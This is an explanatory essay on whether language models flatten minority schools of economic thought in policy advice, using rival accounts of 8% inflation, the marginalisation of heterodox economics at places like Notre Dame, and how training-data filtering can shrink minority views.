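# Do language models flatten minority schools of thought in the policy advice they give?

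## What a minority school of thought is and what it means to flatten one

A school of thought is a tradition within a discipline whose members share premises, methods and, usually, policy conclusions. Most disciplines that advise governments contain several schools, one or two of which dominate the teaching and the journals while the others survive in a few departments and institutes. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text by members of all these schools, but people who ask them for policy advice tend to get a single answer. That answer may represent the smaller schools faithfully or merge them into the majority view. A model flattens a school when it represents the school less faithfully than its adherents would, where adherents are people who hold the school's view and can judge whether someone else has stated it correctly.

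Most of the direct research on this concerns economics, where the schools often disagree about problems that everyone recognises. Inflation is one of them.

### Five answers to 8% inflation

Suppose consumer prices are rising by 8% a year and a finance minister asks what to do. Something similar happened in the US, where inflation rose from 1.7% in February 2021 to a peak of about 9% in June 2022, according to *Unpacking the Causes of Pandemic-Era Inflation in the US*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER).

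New Keynesian economics is the mainstream framework for thinking about central banks. *The Science of Monetary Policy* (Clarida, Galí and Gertler, 1999) set out its advice on interest rates, and *Oil Prices, Monetary Policy and Inflation Surges* (Gagliardone and Gertler, 2023) used a New Keynesian model to explain the recent inflation surge. Post-Keynesians also trace their ideas to John Maynard Keynes but reject much of the New Keynesian framework. *Inflation is always and everywhere … a conflict phenomenon* (Hein, 2023) restated their theory for the same episode. Modern monetary theory (MMT), a close relative of post-Keynesian economics, holds that real resources such as workers and materials, rather than finance, limit what a government can spend. In the policy brief *Is It Time for Rate Hikes?*, two of its proponents, Nersisyan and Wray (2022), opposed higher interest rates. The Austrian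 school follows Ludwig von Mises and Murray Rothbard and distrusts central banking itself. The Mises Institute, a non-profit that promotes the school, published an Austrian account of the surge while it was under way. Among Marxians, Roberts summarised a theory developed with Guglielmo Carchedi in *Late capitalism and inflation* (2024) and disputed the case for high interest rates in *Monetarism and its discontents* (2024). Green Left's *Can Marx’s value theory explain capitalism today?*, a review of the pair's book, covers their advice on wages.

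| School | Diagnosis | Treatment | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Keynesian | Oil price shocks, plus a central bank that reacted late | Raise the policy rate by more than the rise in expected inflation | Gagliardone and Gertler; Clarida and colleagues |
| Post-Keynesian | Firms, workers, government and foreign suppliers together claim more income than the economy produces | Settle the shares through wage coordination and taxes on extra profits; keep long-term real interest rates low | Hein |
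| MMT | Supply disruptions, with some use of pricing power; no excess demand | No rate increases; targeted public investment and a job guarantee | Nersisyan and Wray |
| Austrian | Decades of credit expansion by central banks | Stop the expansion and give money an anchor, for example gold | Mises Institute |
| Marxian | Money has grown faster than the new value that labour creates | No reliance on high interest rates; workers defend their purchasing power in wage talks | Roberts; Green Left |

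The treatments make little sense without the reasoning behind them. The New Keynesian one follows from two equations, which Clarida and colleagues write as

$$x_t = -\varphi\,(i_t - E_t\pi_{t+1}) + E_t x_{t+1} + g_t$$

$$\pi_t = \lambda x_t + \beta E_t\pi_{t+1} + u_t$$

Here $x$ is the output gap (output minus the level it would reach if wages and prices were perfectly flexible), $i$ is the nominal interest rate, $\pi$ is inflation, $E_t$ marks an expectation, and $g$ and $u$ are disturbances. A higher real interest rate, meaning the nominal rate minus expected inflation, reduces demand, and lower demand reduces inflation. If expected inflation rises from 2% to 8%, raising the nominal rate by six points leaves the real rate unchanged, so the central bank has to raise it by more than that to reduce demand. There are exceptions to this rule. Clarida and colleagues want central banks to offset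 demand shocks but accommodate supply shocks, and in Gagliardone and Gertler's model, slow-moving real wages are a reason to tolerate some of the inflation.

Hein argues that inflation persists only while different groups together claim more real income than the economy produces. Suppose imported energy becomes more expensive, leaving the country with less income to share. If firms pass on only the extra cost and workers accept the loss, prices rise once and then stop. They keep rising if firms widen their mark-ups or workers win compensating raises. Higher interest rates add another cost for firms to recover. In Hein's model, they can still bring inflation down, but they also lower employment. Hein would prefer unions and employers to agree on a norm that wages grow at the target inflation rate plus trend productivity growth.

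Nersisyan and Wray looked at what was actually getting dearer. Transport and housing accounted for about 4 points of a 7.4% inflation rate, and people do not usually borrow to buy fuel or pay rent. Rate increases might even push rents up, by discouraging home purchases, and would hold back the investment needed to relieve shortages. (Gagliardone and Gertler left supply chain disruptions out of their model for tractability, on the grounds that these had eased by the end of 2021. The two diagnoses therefore differ partly because of what each pair of authors chose to look at.)

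The Austrian account distinguishes a rise in one price from a rise in all prices. An increase in the oil price makes oil more expensive relative to other goods, and the Mises Institute argues that this leads to general inflation only where earlier credit expansion has left too much money in circulation. On this account, central banks created the excess by fighting deflation for decades, including the harmless kind that comes with rising productivity. One Mises Institute writer sums up the whole programme with a line that Mises used to repeat in his seminar, "No further credit expansion!", and another rules out subsidies, bailouts and price controls.

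Roberts and Carchedi also blame monetary authorities for adding money, but they measure it against the hours of labour worked across the economy, a standard no Austrian would accept. Their "value rate of inflation" is the growth of circulating money minus the growth of new value, measured in those hours. If money grew by 7% and hours by 1%, the value rate would be 6%. According to Green Left, changes in this rate explain over a third of the variation in US consumer price inflation between 1960 and 2018, which is respectable but leaves most of it unexplained.

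### Mainstream, orthodox and heterodox

Economists use three terms to separate the New Keynesian row from the other four, and they dispute what each term means. Iazdi (2023), in *Ortho-Heterodox biases and the economist algorithms of ChatGPT*, reviewed the dispute before surveying Brazilian economists about ChatGPT. "Mainstream" usually refers to a position in the profession. Iazdi follows Dequech in defining mainstream economics as what the most prestigious universities teach, what the most prestigious journals publish, and what wins the main research funds and prizes. "Orthodox" refers to the ideas of the most recent dominant school. At present that is neoclassical economics, which studies fully rational, well-informed individuals who optimise, and the equilibria that result. Some mainstream work is not orthodox, because new ideas tend to enter through graduate seminars and reach undergraduate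 textbooks last.

"Heterodox" is harder to define. If it is defined by its ideas, it covers everything that rejects the orthodoxy, so it has no content of its own and groups together schools that may disagree with each other more than with the orthodoxy. Economists often cite the Austrians as an example. If it is defined by its standing in the profession, it covers work that is unlikely to win the usual funding or appear in the leading journals, partly because the people who control both have shut it out. Others have tried to define it by what heterodox economists have in common. Lawson says they all see society as an open system, which mathematical models can capture only to a limited extent. Dequech objects that every such definition leaves out some recognised heterodox school.

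The label "heterodox" does not fit everyone who receives it. In *What is Heterodox Economics?*, Mearman, Berger and Guizzo (2023) interviewed sixteen senior economists whom they had provisionally classed as heterodox, and three rejected the word. One of the three considered herself part of a pluralist mainstream. A school's standing also varies by country. Iazdi points out that in Brazil, leading graduate programmes teach heterodox economics, and the main national journals and foundations publish and fund it. A post-Keynesian article can therefore be mainstream in Brazil and marginal in the United States.

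It seems best to use "mainstream" only for a school's position in the field and "heterodox" only for its rejection of the mainstream's central premises or methods. The four heterodox schools in the table are also minorities in Europe and the United States. In *The Strange Non-Death of Mainstream Economics*, Decker (2025) guesses that heterodox approaches make up far less than 10% of economics curricula there. Decker is a critic of the mainstream and admits that comprehensive research is lacking, so the figure gives little more than an order of magnitude.

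### Four kinds of flattening

Now suppose the minister asks a language model this question. The model might explain supply shocks and excess demand and recommend higher interest rates with some fiscal restraint, without mentioning any other view. A New Keynesian might find nothing wrong with the answer, but this is omission, because the minister would not learn that anyone disagrees. People also leave out minority views. During the surge, the Marxian economist Richard Wolff complained of a "deafening silence" in US debate about alternatives to rate increases, and Weber (2023), in *A New Economic Policy Playbook*, recalls that critics treated a proposal for targeted price controls in late 2021 as "an act of heresy". A model that leaves these options out may be reproducing the debate accurately.

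A token mention is slightly better than that. The model adds a last sentence to the effect that some heterodox economists prefer incomes policies. The minister now knows that the school exists but not why anyone holds its view, and so cannot weigh it.

Dilution gives the school a proper paragraph but replaces its claim with a weaker one. This diluted summary sounds fair: "Post-Keynesians point out that disputes over wages and profits can add to inflation, so rate increases work best alongside wage moderation." Hein's claim is that conflict over income is the essence of all persistent inflation, that excess demand and energy prices are merely triggers, and that central banks should not use interest rates to fine-tune the economy. Dilution is easy because, as Hein notes, several orthodox models, some of them in textbooks, now treat inflation as conflict. Mainstream economists can accept that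 mechanism without accepting the policy. Iazdi cites Souza Luz and Ribeiro for a harsher view of such borrowing, in which the mainstream absorbs selected heterodox ideas and the rest die off.

The hardest kind of flattening to spot is reasoning from premises the school rejects. A model asked for an Austrian analysis might reply that the central bank kept rates below neutral, let the economy overheat, and should now tighten until inflation is back at 2%. The vocabulary is nearly right, and Austrians do oppose cheap money. But the argument assumes that a central bank should steer demand towards an inflation target, and the Mises Institute holds that trying to stabilise the economy caused the trouble. A similar problem arises with MMT when a model judges the job guarantee by asking how the government will finance it. Nersisyan and Wray (2023), in *An MMT perspective on current inflation*, say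 the question is whether the government can "resource" the spending, meaning whether the workers and materials exist. An evaluation that starts from the budget therefore assumes from the outset that they are wrong.

Anyone who knows that a school exists can notice its absence, but dilution and borrowed premises are mostly visible to adherents. Their judgment is therefore necessary, though it can be wrong. In Iazdi's survey, the more heterodox the economists considered themselves, the more heterodox the bias they tended to see in ChatGPT's policy recommendations, and the same went for the orthodox. Iazdi found no consistent lean in the recommendations, which date from April 2023. Adherents also disagree with each other. In *Inflation theory*, Saad-Filho (2000) sorted Marxian accounts of inflation into three groups, which stress distributive conflict, monopoly power and state intervention in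 credit money respectively. Roberts would probably not accept all three as correct, so a model that presents any one of them as "the Marxian view" has flattened the differences within the school.

### What the user asks for, and left and right

Which of these failures is likely depends on what the user requested. A default answer is what a model gives when the user names no school or viewpoint, as the minister did. A requested answer is what it gives when told to argue or analyse from a named one, such as "respond as a post-Keynesian would". Omission and token mention are mainly risks in default answers. A requested answer is already about the school, so the risks there are dilution and reasoning from foreign premises. A model could do well on one kind of answer and badly on the other, so testing one does not show how it performs on the other. The default answer matters because a minister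 who has never heard of post-Keynesian economics cannot request a post-Keynesian answer.

Political lean is also separate from how a model treats minority schools. Post-Keynesians, MMT economists and Marxians are mostly on the left and Austrians on the right, so a shift to the left would not in itself make a model treat heterodox schools better. The model might recommend a windfall tax and help with energy bills while leaving the central bank to raise rates, which is a left-of-centre policy within a mainstream analysis. A model that shifted right might recommend spending cuts without mentioning credit expansion. The schools also disagree within each political camp. *Reinvigorating Marx’s value theory to understand 21st century capitalism*, a review in Links, reports that Carchedi and Roberts fault MMT for misunderstanding how capitalism creates value. Alliances on method are different again.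 In the interviews by Mearman and colleagues, Austrians, Marxists and institutionalists all wanted more realistic theory. A model's left or right lean is therefore weak evidence of whether it can state any of these positions.

### Three kinds of pluralism

In *Position*, a roadmap for what they call pluralistic alignment, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three standards we could use to judge whether a model treats the schools well.

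The first, Overton pluralism, is named after the Overton window, the range of politically acceptable opinion. Sorensen and colleagues call a response Overton-pluralistic if it contains all the reasonable answers, and they call an answer reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. The minister would get every row of the table that passes that test, but which rows pass depends heavily on who applies it. Few economists accept the labour theory of value, so a panel of economists might well drop the Marxian row, while a panel of voters might keep quite different rows.

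Under steerable pluralism, a model given a question and a requested attribute should produce a response that is consistent with that attribute or follows from it. Sorensen and colleagues list philosophical and political schools of thought among the possible attributes. A model told to answer as an Austrian, for example, would have to reason from credit expansion, not from the output gap. Sorensen and colleagues warn that defining attributes too broadly risks "flattening" complex perspectives, as asking for "the heterodox view" of inflation would.

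A model is distributionally pluralistic if it gives each answer as often as some reference population would. If a thousand users asked it the inflation question, each school's answer should appear about as often as it would among, say, US academic economists. (Sorensen and colleagues present early evidence that post-training, the tuning that follows a model's initial training on text, can reduce this kind of pluralism.) This standard protects minority schools only weakly. If 3% of the population were post-Keynesian, a perfectly calibrated model would give about 970 of the thousand users an answer from some other school, and the definition doesn't require the model to tell them about the post-Keynesian answer.

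### Is it false balance?

The main objection to this inquiry is that advice should follow the evidence. A minister facing 8% inflation needs the best available account of it, and some schools may be small because they lost the argument. Gagliardone and Gertler estimated their model from the effects of oil and monetary shocks, and it tracked US inflation since 2010 even though they had not fitted it to inflation. The Mises Institute article, by contrast, offers a chart of global debt and a historical narrative. Larry Summers has dismissed MMT as "voodoo economics", and Kenneth Rogoff has called it a "recipe for hyperinflation". On this view, an answer with five sections of equal length misleads by making a lopsided dispute look even. Sorensen and colleagues accept that a poorly chosen range of reasonable answers can mislead in this way. They suggest stating the support or certainty for each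 answer, though they add that the models of the time had difficulty doing so.

A model can state a view accurately without giving it much weight. It can report that few economists hold the Austrian theory and that the evidence for it is thin, and still get the theory right. A view also has to be stated accurately before anyone can weigh it against the evidence. Nersisyan and Wray forecast that rate increases would cause high unemployment "without much reduction of inflation pressures". By the middle of 2023, after steep rate increases, US inflation was down to about 3% and unemployment was still below 4%. That counts against their forecast. It counts much less against their diagnosis that supply was the problem, because inflation that fades without a rise in unemployment is roughly what one would expect if they were right about supply. (Gagliardone and Gertler, in the mainstream paper, were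 also wrong when they saw "no immediate end in sight" to high inflation in May 2023.) The common caricature of MMT, that its proponents want more spending and do not worry about inflation, cannot be tested this way because it contains no forecast.

This reply is strongest when a user requests a particular school's view. Someone who asks for the Austrian case and gets a New Keynesian one under an Austrian label has received a wrong description, not more evidence-based advice. The reply is weakest when a default answer omits a school, because any short answer has to leave things out and a standard of accuracy doesn't determine which schools to omit. A model may be right to skip the labour theory of value when a minister asks about interest rates. The choice is harder when a school has modest support but a relevant argument. A sentence or two might then be enough, provided they include the school's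 actual reason and how many economists accept it.

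## How some schools of economics became minorities

Knowing how many economists accept a view helps in judging it, but that number depends on who gets hired, and economists do most of the hiring. A school may be small because it lost an argument or because it lost academic posts, and having fewer posts makes later arguments harder to win. Much of this happened in public at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana.

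### Notre Dame divides its economists

From the 1970s, Notre Dame's economists included post-Keynesians, Marxians and historians of economic thought, according to a 2009 news report excerpted in Dollars & Sense's *Notre Dame to Dissolve Heterodox Econ. Dept.?* A committee of administrators and professors later acknowledged that these economists had come to Notre Dame under "a clear mandate from the administration" to help build an alternative to departments such as Harvard's and Chicago's, according to the press report *Dissident economists fight to be heard*.

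In the University of Notre Dame's *Self-Study* (2013), the present economics department reports that external reviewers in 1997 recommended a new graduate programme, a more rigorous undergraduate degree, and professors who routinely published in the most elite journals. Some of their reasons had nothing to do with schools of thought. The number of economics majors had dropped sharply, few went on to graduate work in the subject, and only six were taking econometrics, the statistical analysis of economic data. But publishing in the leading journals is part of what makes an economist mainstream, so the reviewers were in effect asking a heterodox department to become less heterodox.

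Little changed, and in 2002 the provost appointed a committee, which recommended splitting economics into two departments. The Academic Council approved the split by 39 votes to 3, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Reorganization of economics department approved*. Most of the heterodox economists went into Economics and Policy Studies. Six colleagues formed the core of Economics and Econometrics, which was instructed to become strong in mainstream economics. David Ruccio, one of the heterodox economists, told Remapping Debate (*Mainstream economists on the defensive*) that the official rationale was "separate but equal". In practice, he said, the mainstream department got the PhD programme and the heterodox one could not hire. The student newspaper, The Observer, also reported the hiring ban in *Academic Council votes to dissolve Econ dept* (2010).

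Policy Studies could not hire, so it shrank as its members retired or left. By 2009 it had 11 members, while the mainstream department was on its way to more than twenty appointments in a decade. The university dissolved Policy Studies in 2010. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Economics departments reorganized*, its members kept their tenure and moved to units ranging from poverty studies to the history and philosophy of science. Only one of those who remained at the end joined the department now called Economics.

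That department considers the change a success, and by its own measures it was. Between 2003 and 2013 the number of majors rose from 247 to 422. Enrolment in econometrics rose from six to 180, presumably mainly because the department had made the course compulsory in 2006. The episode did not test any post-Keynesian or Marxian claim. In the University of Notre Dame's *History*, the department traces its origin to growing demand for quantitative work and a mainstream graduate programme. That demand is a reason to hire mainstream economists whether or not the other schools are wrong.

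### Why a small school tends to stay small

In *‘We need to offer something better to the scholars of the future.’*, Heise (2023) attributes the general pattern to the way economists judge research. Outsiders can rarely judge the quality of economic research, so economists' reputations depend on other economists. Universities have more candidates than professorships, and candidates have spent years acquiring skills they can't easily use elsewhere. Universities and candidates therefore both want a common standard, and publication in highly ranked journals provides one.

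Research assessment strengthens the effect. If a government or university scores departments by the rank of the journals they publish in, and heterodox journals rank low, a department that hires a heterodox economist loses points even if the economist's work is good. Heise adds that a few elite US universities train many of the world's economists, control major journals and serve as the model for curricula elsewhere. An economist interviewed for *The future of heterodox economics* (Ghilarducci, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) said that American departments put preserving their status and resources ahead of having new ideas.

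Curricula then keep these schools in the minority. Frederic Lee, a heterodox economist, told Remapping Debate that once graduate programmes stopped teaching them, a whole generation of economists never learned them and so couldn't teach them. David Colander, a historian of economic thought, added that today's textbooks still build on those of the 1940s and 1950s.

Some heterodox departments survive. *Breaking into the Mainstream* (Steelman, 2014) lists left-leaning ones, such as the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, and free-market ones, such as George Mason University, where students can work with Austrian economists. None of them is generally ranked among the top 50 in the US. Nearly all their graduates find jobs as economists, but mostly at liberal arts colleges, branch campuses and non-profits. Few get jobs at the highly ranked research universities that train many of the next generation's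 professors.

Economists have complained about this for decades. In May 1992 the *American Economic Review*, one of the discipline's leading journals, published a plea for "a pluralist and rigorous economics". Its signatories objected that economists praised free competition but did not practise it "in the marketplace of ideas". They wanted a wider range of approaches in scientific debate, journals, training and hiring, and argued that economics would be more rigorous if economists had to face all the arguments.

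Thirty years later, Heise found that the plea had achieved little. Heterodox economists held fewer and fewer professorships, particularly at highly ranked universities, and fewer influential positions on editorial boards and grant-making bodies. In the working-paper version of the article, Heise (2022) cites studies of Germany, Italy and France for this decline and says that the evidence for many other countries is anecdotal. Ghilarducci and colleagues also concluded that heterodox ideas had gained little acceptance in most departments, even after the financial crisis. These assessments come from people who wanted the plea to succeed. Heise expects that most mainstream economists would deny that their discipline lacks pluralism, and quotes Dani Rodrik's view that it contains a wide range of perspectives which professors fail to show to outsiders.

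### The same statement under another name

Formal rules could keep a school small, and so could a tendency among economists to give an argument less credit when it comes from someone outside the mainstream. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, tested for this tendency in 2,425 economists in 19 countries. Between October 2017 and April 2018, the participants rated 15 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements were mainly by prominent mainstream economists and covered subjects such as globalisation, intellectual property and the position of women in economics. One group saw no sources. Everyone else saw each statement randomly attributed to either a mainstream or a less mainstream person, with that person's affiliation and the title of a publication. Participants did not know that some of the attributions were false.

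Average agreement was 3.6 when a statement carried a mainstream name. A less mainstream name lowered it by 0.26 points, equivalent to about one economist in four moving down a step. Removing the name lowered it by 0.41 points. Yet 82% of the participants said that people should reject an argument only for its substance.

Economists agreed more with a statement attributed to a less mainstream scholar than with the same statement attributed to no one, so they were probably responding partly to the authority of a named source, and not only to any hostility they felt toward heterodox economists. The comparison is imperfect because Javdani and Chang told the group without sources that they were withholding the names so that participants would judge the content, which may have made people more critical. Macroeconomists were an exception, which is important for questions like inflation. They agreed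 less with a statement when it was attributed to a less mainstream scholar than when it had no name attached.

Deferring to a source can also be sensible. Suppose an economist cannot check a claim about patents and believes that mainstream economists are right about such claims 80% of the time and other scholars 60% of the time. That economist should agree less when the claim is attributed to a scholar outside the mainstream. Javdani and Chang reply that if mainstream sources really were more credible, the drop in agreement would be about the same for economists of all political views, but it was almost eight times as large on the far right as on the far left. This does not settle the matter, because an economist on the right may have concluded from past debates that Marxian economists are usually wrong, and may apply that conclusion consistently. *Who Said or What Said?* (Javdani and Chang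 2019), an earlier version of the study, reports that changing the name affected experts in the relevant area about as much as non-experts. That result is harder to explain as sensible deference, because experts should have less need to rely on the source.

So the experiment shows that names influence economists more than most of them think is right. It cannot show that the discount is too large, because, as Javdani and Chang acknowledge, nobody has an objective measure of how credible the two groups are. Rating a statement in an online survey is also very different from refereeing a paper or choosing a professor. Only around 15% of those invited took part, though this is a rough estimate and probably too low.

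The choice of names also limits what the result can show about schools. The less mainstream scholars were often to the left of the mainstream ones, so a dislike of heterodox economics is hard to separate from a dislike of the left. Three of the less mainstream scholars, including Sigmund Freud, were not economists. Freud was paired with Friedrich Hayek, who is usually counted as an Austrian economist but served here as the mainstream name. The experiment therefore shows almost nothing about how economists treat the Austrian school.

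### Students defer too, and doctoral students most

Students have protested against narrow teaching. In 2011 some walked out of Gregory Mankiw's economics course at Harvard, and by 2014 students from 65 universities in 30 countries were calling for a more pluralistic education. *Manufacturing 'Economics' Minds* (Javdani and Chang, 2025) describes these protests and reports an experiment on 2,735 economics students in 10 countries. The experiment had the same design as the one on economists and ran in the same months of 2017 and 2018, so the results are older than the publication date suggests.

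The table gives the main effects from both experiments in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. A drop of 0.2 is usually considered small.

| Group | Less mainstream name | No name |
|---|---|---|
| All economists | −0.22 | −0.35 |
| Economists on the far left | −0.05 | −0.33 |
| Economists on the far right | −0.36 | −0.39 |
| Macroeconomists | −0.33 | −0.20 |
| All students | −0.16 | −0.35 |
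| Undergraduate and master's students | −0.09 | −0.27 |
| PhD students | −0.23 | −0.41 |

In one of the statements, Rodrik argued that socialisation within the profession pushes economists to think alike. Three quarters of the students agreed. When the statement was attributed to Anwar Shaikh, a prominent heterodox economist, agreement fell by 0.16 standard deviations.

PhD students reacted to a less mainstream name more than twice as strongly as other students, although they were also the most likely to say that only substance should count. Javdani and Chang suggest that years of mainstream training strengthen the reaction, and that students who dislike the mainstream leave before the doctorate. They cannot separate these explanations, because they compared different students at one point in time rather than following the same students through a degree. Second-year undergraduates may also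 not know who Shaikh or Rodrik is, in which case swapping or removing the names would affect them less. It is also unclear how typical the students were, because Javdani and Chang often had to ask department officials to pass on the invitation and could not tell how many students received it.

### The case that the minority schools lost the argument

Most mainstream economists would explain this differently. John Campbell, then chair of economics at Harvard, told Remapping Debate that the field changes when good new ideas replace older ones, and that there will always be "fringe views" that fail to do so. On this account, journals and hiring committees are working as they should, and keeping every school alive for the sake of variety would waste posts that could have gone to better researchers.

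In the middle of the twentieth century, Milton Friedman and George Stigler challenged Keynesian orthodoxy from the University of Chicago. Steelman recalls that within two decades they were at the forefront of the profession. Their success suggests that a minority with strong arguments can win. But Chicago already had a strong economics department when they began, and the challenge would have been harder from a department that was not allowed to hire.

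Heterodox economists make some of the same criticisms of themselves. Geoffrey Hodgson, who helped publish the 1992 plea, argued in a 2019 book that heterodox economics lacks a shared identity, has poor quality control and sometimes lets ideology overpower theory. He warned that groups that define themselves by opposition attract people who misunderstand what they oppose. Ghilarducci and colleagues call heterodox theory uneven and sometimes weak, and say that neglect of empirical work and policy has isolated it further.

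The mainstream has also changed, which removes some of the reasons for leaving it. Ghilarducci and colleagues point to behavioural economics, to models in which some people know more than others, and to the growing use of monopsony theory, in which employers have the power to hold down wages. A labour economist no longer has to join a minority school to study power over wages. If the useful parts of heterodox economics end up in the mainstream, a decline in the number of heterodox economists is less of a loss.

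Absorption can change an idea. Heise writes that Keynes was too important to exclude, so economists reworked his theory until it fitted the framework it had challenged. Javdani and Chang report a similar complaint about the CORE Econ project, which reformed introductory teaching in response to criticism. Critics of the project say it fits neoclassical, Marxian and Keynesian ideas into a single framework and so hides the conflicts between them. If they are right, the course dilutes these schools before any language model is involved.

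Heise objects that Hodgson provides no evidence that heterodox research is worse. Economists have also sometimes judged it without reading much of it. Robert Solow, a leading mainstream Keynesian, said in 1983 that he could not find a positive doctrine in post-Keynesian economics, but added, "I must confess that I have never tried very hard". Politics also played a part. Remapping Debate quotes Colander as saying that American universities pushed out economists they considered radical in the McCarthy era. Campbell accepted that this happened but doubted that it did much to limit these schools' success between 1960 and 2010. Lee's point about teaching is the natural answer, since a school that lost its teachers in the 1950s would have had fewer students to make its case in the 1970s.

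Both explanations are probably partly right. Heise concedes that a school held in low esteem loses posts, and that a lack of posts can make its work less visible and probably worse. Once low esteem and a lack of posts reinforce each other, a school's present weakness is poor evidence of what started its decline.

### Minsky after 2008

One way to test the two explanations is to look at an idea whose standing changed suddenly. Hyman Minsky, whom post-Keynesians count as one of their own, argued that financial crises grow out of calm periods, without any large outside shock. At first, borrowers can repay their debts from their income. As good years go by, borrowers and lenders become more confident, and more borrowers can cover only the interest, or can pay nothing unless the price of what they bought keeps rising. Eventually a small disappointment forces many of them to sell at once.

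The crisis of 2007–2008 looked very much like the kind Minsky had described. Paul Krugman wrote in 2009 that nothing in the prevailing models had suggested such a collapse was possible. If schools rise and fall with the success of their ideas, Minsky's theory should have moved towards the centre of the discipline after the crisis, whereas economists should have gone on ignoring it if exclusion explains everything.

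According to Ghilarducci and colleagues, economists honoured Minsky, widely cited his model of financial fragility and made some effort to include finance in their analysis. But they never integrated his theory into their core thinking, and it did not reach undergraduate textbooks. This is the judgement of critics of the mainstream, and a count of textbook pages would be better evidence.

A mainstream economist could defend this outcome. A theory that predicts a crisis after a long boom, without saying when, will look right sooner or later, and one crisis is not much of a test. Economists can also watch debt levels more closely without accepting the rest of post-Keynesian economics. Ghilarducci and colleagues themselves say that heterodox economists had no complete alternative ready, and a mainstream colleague told Heise that heterodox economics missed its historic chance after the crisis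 while the mainstream reacted swiftly. Still, Campbell's account implies that a success of this size should have earned the theory at least a place in basic teaching. It apparently didn't, which suggests that textbooks and training change slowly even when the evidence is strong.

### Brazil made a different choice

*Manufacturing Pluralism in Brazilian Economics* (Fernandez and Suprinyak, 2019) traces the strong position of Brazil's heterodox economists, which Iazdi described, partly to a decision in the early 1970s. The national economics association, ANPEC, admitted the University of Campinas's heterodox programme even though the Getúlio Vargas Foundation, one of the association's most prestigious members, threatened to withdraw.

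Heterodox economics in Brazil had help from abroad. According to Suprinyak and Fernández, in *La Fundación Ford y la formación*, the American Ford Foundation financed economics there, and repression after the 1964 military coup convinced the foundation that it should defend intellectual tolerance in the country. Official rules later helped too. Qualis, the system that ranks journals for the assessment of Brazilian graduate programmes, places heterodox journals high, so a department can hire a heterodox economist without losing points.

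Brazilian economists also stood out in Javdani and Chang's experiment. Changing a mainstream name to a less mainstream one had almost no effect on them (an increase of 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.17). The estimate is imprecise, but it makes a drop as large as the international average unlikely. Brazil's institutions may not be the reason, though, because economists in Austria showed no drop either.

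*Capes' evaluation and the field of Economics* argues that Brazil's official criteria for assessing graduate programmes push researchers towards American-style mainstream work and penalise other approaches. Heise also sees signs of pressure on pluralism in Brazil, citing work by Guizzo Archela, Mearman and Berger on the national curriculum framework. Even so, post-Keynesians in Campinas still have the standing that those at Notre Dame lost. The economists Iazdi surveyed about ChatGPT work in Brazil, so they may differ from American economists on which views are marginal.

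Heise argues against Hodgson that if poor quality explained the low standing of heterodox economics, its standing would also be low in Brazil, which it is not. But Brazilian heterodox economists owe their position partly to an association's vote and a foundation's support, so their success does not prove that their work is good. The closure at Notre Dame likewise does not prove that the work there was poor.

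### What a model takes over from the published record

A language model learns from what people wrote, and universities and journals strongly influenced who could write economics for a living. After 2003, one Notre Dame department gained researchers every year and the other gained none. That alone made the number of their later publications differ, regardless of quality. A model that gives each school space in proportion to its share of the literature would pass this difference on to its users, even if the people who assembled its training text had no view about economics.

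Training text also contains arguments, so a model can in principle learn why economists rejected a school as well as how often they mention it. But outsiders write much of the text about a small school, and some of them, like Solow, have not tried very hard to understand it. A model that reproduces the published record will usually give sound advice when it leaves out a school that the profession dropped for good reasons. It will also leave out schools dropped for bad reasons, and adding more text from the same journals won't correct that mistake.

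## How a minority view can shrink between the training text and the answer

Suppose one in ten texts about inflation argues, as Hein does, that persistent inflation comes from conflict over income. A model whose answers matched these proportions would give that account to 100 of every 1,000 people who asked. In practice the number could be far lower or, less obviously, higher, because each stage of building the model can change the proportion. Developers choose and filter the text, train the model to predict it, and then tune it towards answers that people rate highly.

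### What the training text contains

Even companies that let anyone download their models rarely disclose what they trained them on, as *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) points out in presenting a public collection of 23.6 billion web pages. The best evidence therefore comes from open projects such as Olmo 3, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives this breakdown of the 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the main training mix:

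| Source | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1% |
| PDFs, mostly academic | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 2.6% |
| Scientific preprints with their formulas | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% |

Most training text comes from web pages, so a school's share of it probably depends more on what its members put online than on what they publish in journals. This may help some small schools. The Mises Institute has few professors behind it but a large website, and Marxians such as Roberts write blogs. Heterodox economics could therefore have a larger share of the training text than of academic jobs, which would partly offset its exclusion from university departments.

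Books matter too, because schools often set out their premises at length in them. Olmo 3's mix has no separate collection of books apart from Wikibooks, though some books are presumably among the PDFs. Copyright can also favour one school over another. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents a corpus of only public-domain and openly licensed text. That rule would admit a nineteenth-century translation of Marx's *Capital* but presumably exclude Minsky's books.

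Nobody appears to have measured the share of any heterodox school in a training corpus, or of heterodox economics as a whole, so the 10% is an assumption. *Essential-Web v1.0* comes closest to providing the tools for a count, since every page in it has a subject code like those in a library (5 for science, 51 for mathematics, 512 for algebra). The codes don't distinguish schools within a discipline, but a researcher could use them to pull out the economics pages and then sort a sample by school, which would take much less work than starting from the whole web.

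Researchers have measured political leaning instead. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to label samples of documents from several open training sets as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In the sets for pre-training, the first stage, when a model learns to predict text, left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. Over 90% of documents were neutral. Ceron and colleagues also compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues with those of models trained on them, and found an average correlation of 0.88.

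That correlation is some evidence that the corpus matters, but it is based on eight issues and does not establish cause. Like other measures of left and right, it gives little information about how well the corpus covers any school of thought.

### What filters and paywalls remove

Olmo 3's developers started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept only a small fraction in its training mix. They removed about 85% using a filter that kept only English and rules against spam, adult content, heavy repetition and text of unsuitable length. Removing duplicates then cut the remaining 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion.

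An English-only language filter would remove a post-Keynesian paper written in Portuguese at Campinas. Which economic views appear marginal in the remaining text therefore depends mainly on countries where heterodox economists hold few academic posts.

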